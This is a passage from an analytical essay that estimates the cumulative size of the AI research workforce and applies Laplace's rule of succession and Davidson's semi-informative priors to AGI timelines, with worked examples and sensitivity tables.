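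If each range is a 90% interval, and each estimate is as likely to be too high by a given factor as too low by the same factor, the 90% interval for the total is about 1.0 to 4.0 million, a fourfold range instead of a tenfold one.

But the errors are correlated, because the same assumptions affect several periods. If 1.3 researcher-years per paper is twice the true value for 2024, it is probably too high for 2005 as well. If counting doctorates misses half of today's researchers, it probably missed many in the 1990s too. If three-quarters of the variance in each period's error comes from a shared cause, the interval widens to about 0.6 to 5.0 million, almost as wide as the simple sum of the extremes.

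A wider definition of AI research raises the estimate for every period, because anyone who counts a speech-recognition engineer in 1975 should also count a similar engineer in 2025. It therefore makes no sense to combine a narrow count of one decade with a broad count of another. It is also misleading to give 380,000 to 17 million as a single range, because most of that spread disappears once the reader decides what to count, a choice that further evidence cannot settle.

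### Errors in level and errors in growth

Suppose that N(t) is the true workforce in year t and that a record captures a fraction f(t) of it. The recorded number is then M(t) = f(t) × N(t), and with continuous growth rates,

growth of M = growth of N + growth of f

A constant f below 1 lowers the running total but leaves both the growth rate and the ratio of cumulative to current effort correct.

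Muehlhauser and Sinick used similar reasoning when they compared AI with computer science. They noted that a source that undercounts one field is likely to undercount the other too, so the ratio between them is more accurate than either count. For example, if a database includes 60% of AI papers and 70% of computer science papers, its counts are 40% and 30% too low, but AI's share of computer science is only 14% too low.

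If the definition of AI widens over time, f rises and some of the measured growth is false. In the central case, the middle definition grows from an average of 23,000 people in 2000–11 to 133,000 in 2023–26, or about 9.7% a year over the 19 years between the periods' midpoints. The narrow definition grows by 13.1% a year because the share of the work called AI rises from half to 90%. About three percentage points of its annual growth therefore come from relabelling.

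The label "AI" has also narrowed at times. Haigh writes in Communications of the ACM that neural networks had vanished from AI textbooks by the 1980s, and that a leading 1995 textbook gave them one chapter out of 27. In the 1990s, companies began to call rule-based automation "business logic" instead of expert systems. Counting only work labeled AI would have exaggerated both the slump after 1987 and the later recovery.

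Changes in a society's popularity can have the same effect. SIGART had 3,500 members in 1978, as Haigh reported in Communications of the ACM, but Muehlhauser and Sinick found that its successor, SIGAI, had "more than 1,000 members" in 2014. If membership measured the size of the field, AI could have shrunk by as much as two-thirds while the number of AI papers rose more than twentyfold.

Converting papers to research effort at a constant rate can make growth look too slow. According to Poleg's *Authors per AI Research Paper*, AI papers have more authors on average than they did three decades ago. If the average paper in the 1990s had half as many authors as now, and each spent as much time on it as authors do now, the high figure for 1987–99 would fall from 24,000 to 12,000. Halving the paper-based figures for every period before 2012 would lower the high total by only 12%, to 4.7 million,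 but it would double the growth in the high figures between 2000–11 and 2012–22, from 2.8-fold to 5.7-fold.

Using one classification for all years avoids some of these errors. *Trajectories and Comparative Analysis of Global Countries Dominating AI Publications, 2000-2025* uses OpenAlex's fields of study instead of keyword searches for this reason. But OpenAlex keeps updating its fields, so comparisons between years are valid only if OpenAlex reclassifies old papers under the new rules.

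### How unusual is a tenfold range?

Official statistics on researchers are more precise, mainly because governments survey employers directly and follow common rules. The OECD's *Frascati Manual* recommends collecting both headcounts and full-time equivalents. Counting only people whose main job is research would understate the effort, while counting everyone who does any research would overstate it. The manual also limits each person to one full-time equivalent per year, even a professor who works for several organisations.

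The manual suggests checking whether people who spend less than a tenth of their time on research, or about 20 working days a year, make a significant contribution. Excluding them can greatly reduce a headcount with little effect on researcher-years. In the worked example for 2024, 860,000 people contributed 344,000 researcher-years. If 400,000 of them spent 5% of their time on AI research, leaving them out would reduce the headcount by 47% but researcher-years by 6%.

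Even with good surveys, results depend on the definition. An OECD working paper estimates the AI workforce from job vacancies and employment data, much as Subbu Rathinam and Kinoshita did. It counts workers who have the skills to develop AI systems, whether or not they use those skills in their current job. Such choices can change the result greatly, as when Subbu Rathinam and Kinoshita's two counts for one country in one month differed 54-fold.

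The history of science as a whole is a closer comparison, because it also covers a long period. Price's doubling time of 15 years for the number of scientists fell between two other figures of his that Muehlhauser and Sinick quote, 20 years by stricter measures of quality and 10 years by looser ones. Over 70 years, doubling every 20 years gives 11-fold growth and doubling every 10 years gives 128-fold growth, so the choice of standard alone changes the result by a factor of more than eleven.

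Recent figures for doctorate-holders are less uncertain, but still inexact. Muehlhauser and Sinick quote growth of 2.4% a year for Americans with doctorates in science and engineering, and 3.8% for those who also worked in science and engineering occupations. If both rates continued for 70 years, the results would differ by a factor of 2.6. A tenfold range is therefore wide compared with modern surveys, but not unusual for a field that nobody surveyed and whose boundaries kept changing.

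### The most useful measurement

Measuring the share of working time that AI authors and developers spend on research into methods would narrow the range most. It would resolve much of the difference between the estimates based on papers and those based on doctorates.

A survey could ask 1,000 randomly chosen people who recently published AI papers, and 1,000 randomly chosen company developers, what share of the past year they spent on research. Even if the answers had a standard deviation of 30 percentage points, the sampling error for each group's average would be only about two points either way. Busy researchers not responding would probably cause a larger error, as would disagreement about what counts as research. The survey would therefore need to define research clearly and compare some answers with employers' time records.

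Such a survey would measure only the present workforce. The total would still depend on past growth, and in the earlier estimates the total ranges from 5 to 12 times a recent year's effort. If the survey measured the current workforce to within about 10%, the highest estimate for the middle definition would be about three times the lowest, instead of ten times.

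## How does growth after 2012 change the number of trials?

A forecaster can treat AI research since 1956 as a series of trials, or attempts to build AGI, that have all failed, and use their number to estimate the chance that a later trial succeeds. The estimate depends on what counts as one trial, because most AI research is recent. The years since 2012 make up a fifth of the time since 1956 but may contain nine-tenths of the work.

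### Laplace's rule of succession

The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace asked how likely the sun is to rise tomorrow if all we know is that it has risen every day so far. He treated each day as a trial with the same unknown probability of success, and assumed that before the first trial all values of this probability from 0 to 1 are equally likely. Under these assumptions, if n trials have all failed, the chance that the next one succeeds is 1/(n+2). Epoch AI's *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2022) explains this as adding two imaginary trials to the real ones, one success and one failure. Without them, the estimated chance of success after only failures would be zero.

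For several trials in a row, we multiply the chances of failure:

(n+1)/(n+2) × (n+2)/(n+3) × … × (n+k)/(n+k+1) = (n+1)/(n+k+1)

The chance of at least one success in the next k trials is therefore

1 − (n+1)/(n+k+1) = k/(n+k+1)

Davidson began with this rule. By the end of 2020, 64 years had passed without AGI, and 16 more remained until the end of 2036, so the rule gave a 16/81, or 20%, chance of AGI by then. He thought this was too high because the same rule gives a 50% chance of success in the first year of research and 91% in the first ten, and ambitious research projects rarely succeed that quickly.

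The dispute over the rule is much older than AI. Zabell (1989) traced the arguments of the rule's critics and defenders to see how far probability can justify induction, or reasoning from past cases to future ones.

### A worked example

A calendar-year trial is one year of elapsed time. An absolute trial is a fixed number of researcher-years, here one. A percentage trial is a 1% increase in cumulative effort, so it takes 1,000 researcher-years when the total is 100,000 and 10,000 when the total is a million.

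Suppose that AI had 10,000 full-time researchers in 2012, that their number had grown by 10% a year since 1956, and that it grew by 25% a year from 2012 to 2026. The continuous growth rates are ln 1.10 = 0.0953 and ln 1.25 = 0.2231. Suppose also that nobody has built AGI by the end of 2026.

1. The workforce was 10,000 / 1.10⁵⁶ = 48 in 1956, and 10,000 × 1.25¹⁴ = 227,000 in 2026.
2. The effort from 1956 to 2012 was (10,000 − 48) / 0.0953 = 104,000 researcher-years.
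3. The effort from 2012 to 2026 was (227,000 − 10,000) / 0.2231 = 974,000 researcher-years.
4. Four more years of 25% growth would bring the workforce to 555,000 and add 1,469,000 researcher-years.

Counting percentage trials also requires a figure for the work done before 1956, since a percentage increase from zero is undefined. Davidson assumed that the field was already growing steadily by then, which in this example gives 48 / 0.0953 = 505 researcher-years. The total rises to 105,000 by 2012, 1.08 million by 2026 and 2.55 million by 2030. The number of 1% increases between two totals is the natural logarithm of their ratio divided by ln 1.01.

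| | Calendar-year trials | Percentage trials | Absolute trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1956–2012 | 56 | 536 | 104,000 |
| 2012–2026 | 14 | 234 | 974,000 |
| Share since 2012 | 20% | 30% | 90% |
| 2026–2030 | 4 | 86 | 1,469,000 |
| Chance of AGI in 2026–2030 | 4/75 = 5% | 86/857 = 10% | 58% |

Only 30% of percentage trials have occurred since 2012 because cumulative effort responds slowly when growth speeds up. Cumulative effort grew by less than 11% in the first year after 2012 but by almost 24% a year by 2026, so the next four years contain more percentage trials per year than the previous fourteen.

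The assumption about work before 1956 matters too. Davidson's assumption gives 505 researcher-years in this example, but using the generous earlier estimate of 275 for 1945 to 1956 lowers the 10% to 9%. Starting from one researcher-year, roughly the size of the Dartmouth project, would lower it to 6%, because the total would have gone through many more 1% increases by 2026.

### Why the three answers differ so much

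Laplace's rule gives the first trial a 50% chance of success, whatever a trial is. Defining a trial as one researcher-year therefore assumes that a single person had an even chance of building AGI in a year. With the 48 researchers in the example, the chance of AGI in the first year of research would have been 98%, compared with 91% with percentage trials and 50% with calendar-year trials.

In 1956, the rule would have given n failures in a row a probability of 1/(n+1). The probability of no AGI by 2026 was therefore 1 in 71 with calendar-year trials, about 1 in 770 with percentage trials and less than 1 in a million with absolute trials. If a forecaster began with equal confidence in the three versions, updating by Bayes' rule gives a weight of about 92% to calendar-year trials, 8% to percentage trials and 0.006% to absolute trials. The combined chance of AGI in the next four years is then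 5.7%, and the 58% estimate from absolute trials has almost no effect on it.

Changing the size of a trial without changing its unit has less effect on the forecast. Using months instead of years raises the 5.3% for the next four years to 5.4%. The effect is larger for the first ten years of research, when the rule gave AGI a 91% chance of arriving with one-year trials, 99% with one-month trials and 83% with two-year trials. Sevilla and Erdil (2022) proposed a correction that removes this dependence in *A time-invariant version of Laplace’s rule*. For something that has never happened, it divides the future period by the past and future periods combined, which gives 4/74 here. The correction does not settle whether to measure those periods in years or researcher-years.

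### Errors in the count and errors in growth

The 58% does not depend on knowing how many researchers there have been. If a count finds only a fraction f of the true effort in every period, the formula becomes

fk / (fn + fk + 1)

The 1 is negligible when there are hundreds of thousands of trials, so f cancels. If the count missed nine-tenths of researchers throughout the period, the result would still be 58%.

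An error in the growth rate does not cancel out. The table shows results for different growth rates between 2012 and 2030, with everything else held the same. The calendar-year result is 5% at every growth rate.

| Growth per year since 2012 | Percentage trials | Absolute trials |
|---|---|---|
| 15% | 7% | 41% |
| 20% | 9% | 50% |
| 25% | 10% | 58% |
| 30% | 11% | 64% |

If five of the 25 percentage points of growth came from people relabelling their work as AI, the absolute chance over the next four years would fall from 58% to 50%. Based on publication counts, cumulative effort is about 12 times a recent year's effort, compared with less than five times in the example. With that ratio and 9% growth, the chance is 28%.

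Work done by AI systems could raise the results. If AI tripled the effective effort in each of the next four years, the absolute result would rise to 80% and the percentage result to 17%. The calendar-year result would stay at 5% because it doesn't depend on how much work is done each year.

### Setting the first-trial probability separately

To avoid Laplace's 50%, Davidson let the forecaster choose the probability that the first trial succeeds. If it is 1/N, the chance of success in the next k trials after n failures is

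k / (N + n + k − 1)

With N = 2, this is Laplace's rule. With a larger N, the forecaster expected the task to be hard from the start and gave it an even chance of success within the first N − 1 trials.

For absolute trials, the size of the workforce matters. Suppose someone in 1956 gave AGI an even chance of arriving within 10 million researcher-years, so N is about 10 million. The worked example has 1.08 million researcher-years so far and 1.47 million in the next four years, so the chance of AGI in those four years is 1.47 / (10 + 1.08 + 1.47), or 12%. If we keep the same growth but scale past effort to the low and high totals for the middle definition, 540,000 and 5.3 million, the chance becomes 7% or 32%. Laplace's rule gives 58% in both cases.

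Undercounting research by a constant factor still doesn't change the number of percentage trials, as long as the same factor applies to work done before 1956. For example, tripling every figure leaves the number of 1% increases unchanged.

### Davidson's forecast of 2021

Davidson preferred percentage trials to absolute ones because he was unsure how much effort AGI would take, even to within an order of magnitude. With absolute trials, nearly all the probability falls within one or two orders of magnitude of effort. If cumulative effort grows by 25% a year, for example, the middle 80% of the probability falls within a span of about 20 years.

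Davidson also derived percentage trials from Charles Jones's model of technical progress. If λ is 1, the model implies that technology is proportional to cumulative effort raised to the power 1/β. With β = 0.5, every 1% increase in cumulative effort improves technology by about 2%, however advanced it already is. He then assumed that each 1% improvement in technology has the same chance of producing AGI, which he acknowledged was a substantial assumption.

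For calendar-year trials he chose a first-trial probability of 1 in 300, which implies a 25% chance of AGI within a century. One basis for this was a list of 11 ambitious technologies that scientific fields had achieved, with a median time of 75 years. He lowered the odds because such a list leaves out failures. Another was an estimate that an open mathematical conjecture had about a 1 in 170 chance of being solved in any given year. Davidson called all this evidence weak and thought others could reasonably differ by a factor of three or more. (Epoch AI gives his first-trial probability as 4%, but that is the resulting chance of AGI by 2036.)

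He then asked what growth in researchers was implicit in those odds. His main benchmark for normal growth was 4.3% a year, the average for all American research from 1930 to 2014. If the number of AI researchers grew at that rate, percentage trials would give the same forecast as calendar-year trials, and each year would count for more if it grew faster.

From the 3 to 21% a year that his proxies gave for AI, Davidson preferred the 11.4% growth in peer-reviewed papers, which he rounded to 11%. At that rate, a year adds about two and a half times as many percentage trials as a normal year (ln 1.11 / ln 1.043 = 2.5). The 64 years to 2020 therefore count as 159 normal years and the 16 years to 2036 as 40, so the chance of AGI by 2036 is

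40 / (300 + 159 + 40 − 1) = 8%

The calendar-year figure was 4.2%. The table shows how the result depends on AI's growth rate and on what growth rate counts as normal. The higher benchmark, 8.6%, is near the top of the growth rates for individual research fields.

| Growth in AI researchers per year | Normal growth of 4.3% | Normal growth of 8.6% |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | 3.2% | 1.8% |
| 7% | 6.0% | 3.6% |
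| 11% | 7.9% | 5.1% |
| 16% | 9.7% | 6.5% |
| 21% | 11% | 7.6% |

Growth seven times as fast raises the chance only three- or fourfold, because faster growth increases the number of past failures as well as the number of future trials. The first-trial probability matters at least as much as the growth rate. With 11% growth and the lower benchmark, the chance is 3.3% if the first-trial probability is 1 in 1,000 and 13% if it is 1 in 100.

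Two other choices roughly offset each other. Starting the count in 2000 instead of 1956 raised the central estimate from 8% to 10%, because it removed most of the failures. Counting half an imaginary success at the start instead of a whole one lowered the estimate to 6%, because it made the forecast respond more strongly to failure.

Davidson assumed that growth was constant from 1956 to 2036. He calculated that slower growth before 2020 would make little difference because, although there would be fewer past failures, the total would take time to catch up with the faster growth. In the worked example, growth changes more, from 10% to 25%. With his first-trial probability and the 4.3% benchmark, this gives about a 4% chance of AGI in the next four years, compared with 1.1% for calendar-year trials. So fast growth after 2012 nearly quadruples the chance, but it remains small.

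### Forecasts in late 2026

For 2027 alone, Laplace's rule gives AGI a chance of 1.4% with calendar-year trials, 2.7% with percentage trials and 19% with absolute trials. Some forecasts made in late 2026 were far higher. The AI Futures Project, for example, expected AI that can replace the best human researchers to arrive in 2027 unless there was a deliberate slowdown. AGI would also have to do nearly every other cognitive task, but that difference does not explain most of the gap.

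The main reason is that trial models leave out what AI systems can do. Davidson left this out deliberately, to find a starting point that other evidence could change. In 2021 he thought the omission made his near-term probabilities too high, because the systems of the time were far from AGI. Ruling out AGI by the end of 2025 lowered his overall estimate for 2036, which combined several kinds of trial, from 8% to 4.6%.

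By late 2026, when AI systems were doing a growing share of AI research, the same omission probably made the probabilities too low. Davidson's report now carries an editor's note that some of its content may be outdated. Forecasters can still use the method to decide how much weight to give to seventy years without AGI, but in 2026 they have much better evidence about the next few years than the number of failed trials.

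### Is building AGI a series of trials?

Critics of the trial model object that inventions do not have constant odds. Inventors in ancient Greece could not have made an electric light bulb, however many of them tried, because they lacked the materials and the theory. By the time Thomas Edison succeeded, others had been patenting bulbs for about 40 years. His search through thousands of possible filaments did resemble a series of trials with constant odds, but it was only a short, final part of a long process. If AGI is similar, failures in the 1960s are almost no evidence about the chance of success now.

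One response is to start the count later, when success had become possible. Davidson also built models in which researchers must complete several steps, some in a fixed order. In these models, AGI had almost no chance of arriving in the early years, but after 20 to 50 years of research the results were within a factor of two of the simple model's. Under the models' assumptions, only one step might remain by then.

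This reply is weaker if we know that several steps remain. Davidson calculated the chance of AGI by 2036 by applying Laplace's rule to each unfinished step, assuming that people had worked on all of them since 1956. The chance was 20% with one step left, 4% with two and 0.8% with three. These figures treat the steps as independent, so solving a thousand of them would give no information about the next. Davidson considered that assumption extreme. The simple model is therefore reasonable only for someone who does not know what is missing.

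### Duplicated work and waiting

A thousand researchers may not achieve ten times as much in a year as a hundred. Some will try the same ideas, and some steps take time however many people are available, such as waiting for results before starting an experiment that depends on them.

Duplication is a serious problem for absolute trials. Raising each year's workforce in the worked example to the power 0.39, the value of λ for the chess program Stockfish, lowers the absolute result from 58% to 24%, but the percentage result only from 10% to 8.5%.

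Duplication doesn't change the result of Davidson's own calculation, because he compared AI with a normal field. If extra researchers are equally likely to duplicate work in both, AI's advantage from faster growth stays the same. This would not hold if AI had grown so fast that duplication became worse there than in other fields, for instance because many new researchers were working on the same few methods.

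Percentage trials count a thousand people working for one year the same as a hundred people working for ten, so they don't reflect how long the work took. Davidson also tried a definition in which the number of trials in a year depends on the logarithm of that year's workforce, which gives more weight to work spread over many years. In the worked example, Laplace's rule with this definition gives 9%, close to the result for percentage trials. Davidson found the definition's results plausible but preferred percentage trials because they follow from Jones's model.

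### Research that is not aimed at AGI

Much recent AI research may have little to do with AGI. A person who adapts an image classifier to detect crop diseases adds to the broad count of AI effort but probably does not bring AGI closer. If such work makes up a growing share of the total, recent researcher-years should get less weight than earlier ones.

The effect depends on when the share of research relevant to AGI changed. If all research before 2012 was relevant but only half of the research since then has been, the absolute result falls from 58% to 55%. The percentage result hardly changes, because past effort since 2012 and future effort are both halved. A steady decline has a larger effect. If the relevant share has fallen by 5% a year since 2012 and continues to do so, relevant effort grows by about 19% a year instead of 25%, and the absolute and percentage results fall to 48% and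 8%.

The share of research relevant to AGI could also have risen, since many researchers before 2012 worked on narrow problems such as scheduling or medical diagnosis, and several of the companies that train the strongest models now openly pursue AGI. Nobody has measured this share for either period. Counting only work that meets the middle definition excludes most applied research, but it cannot show which new methods will matter.
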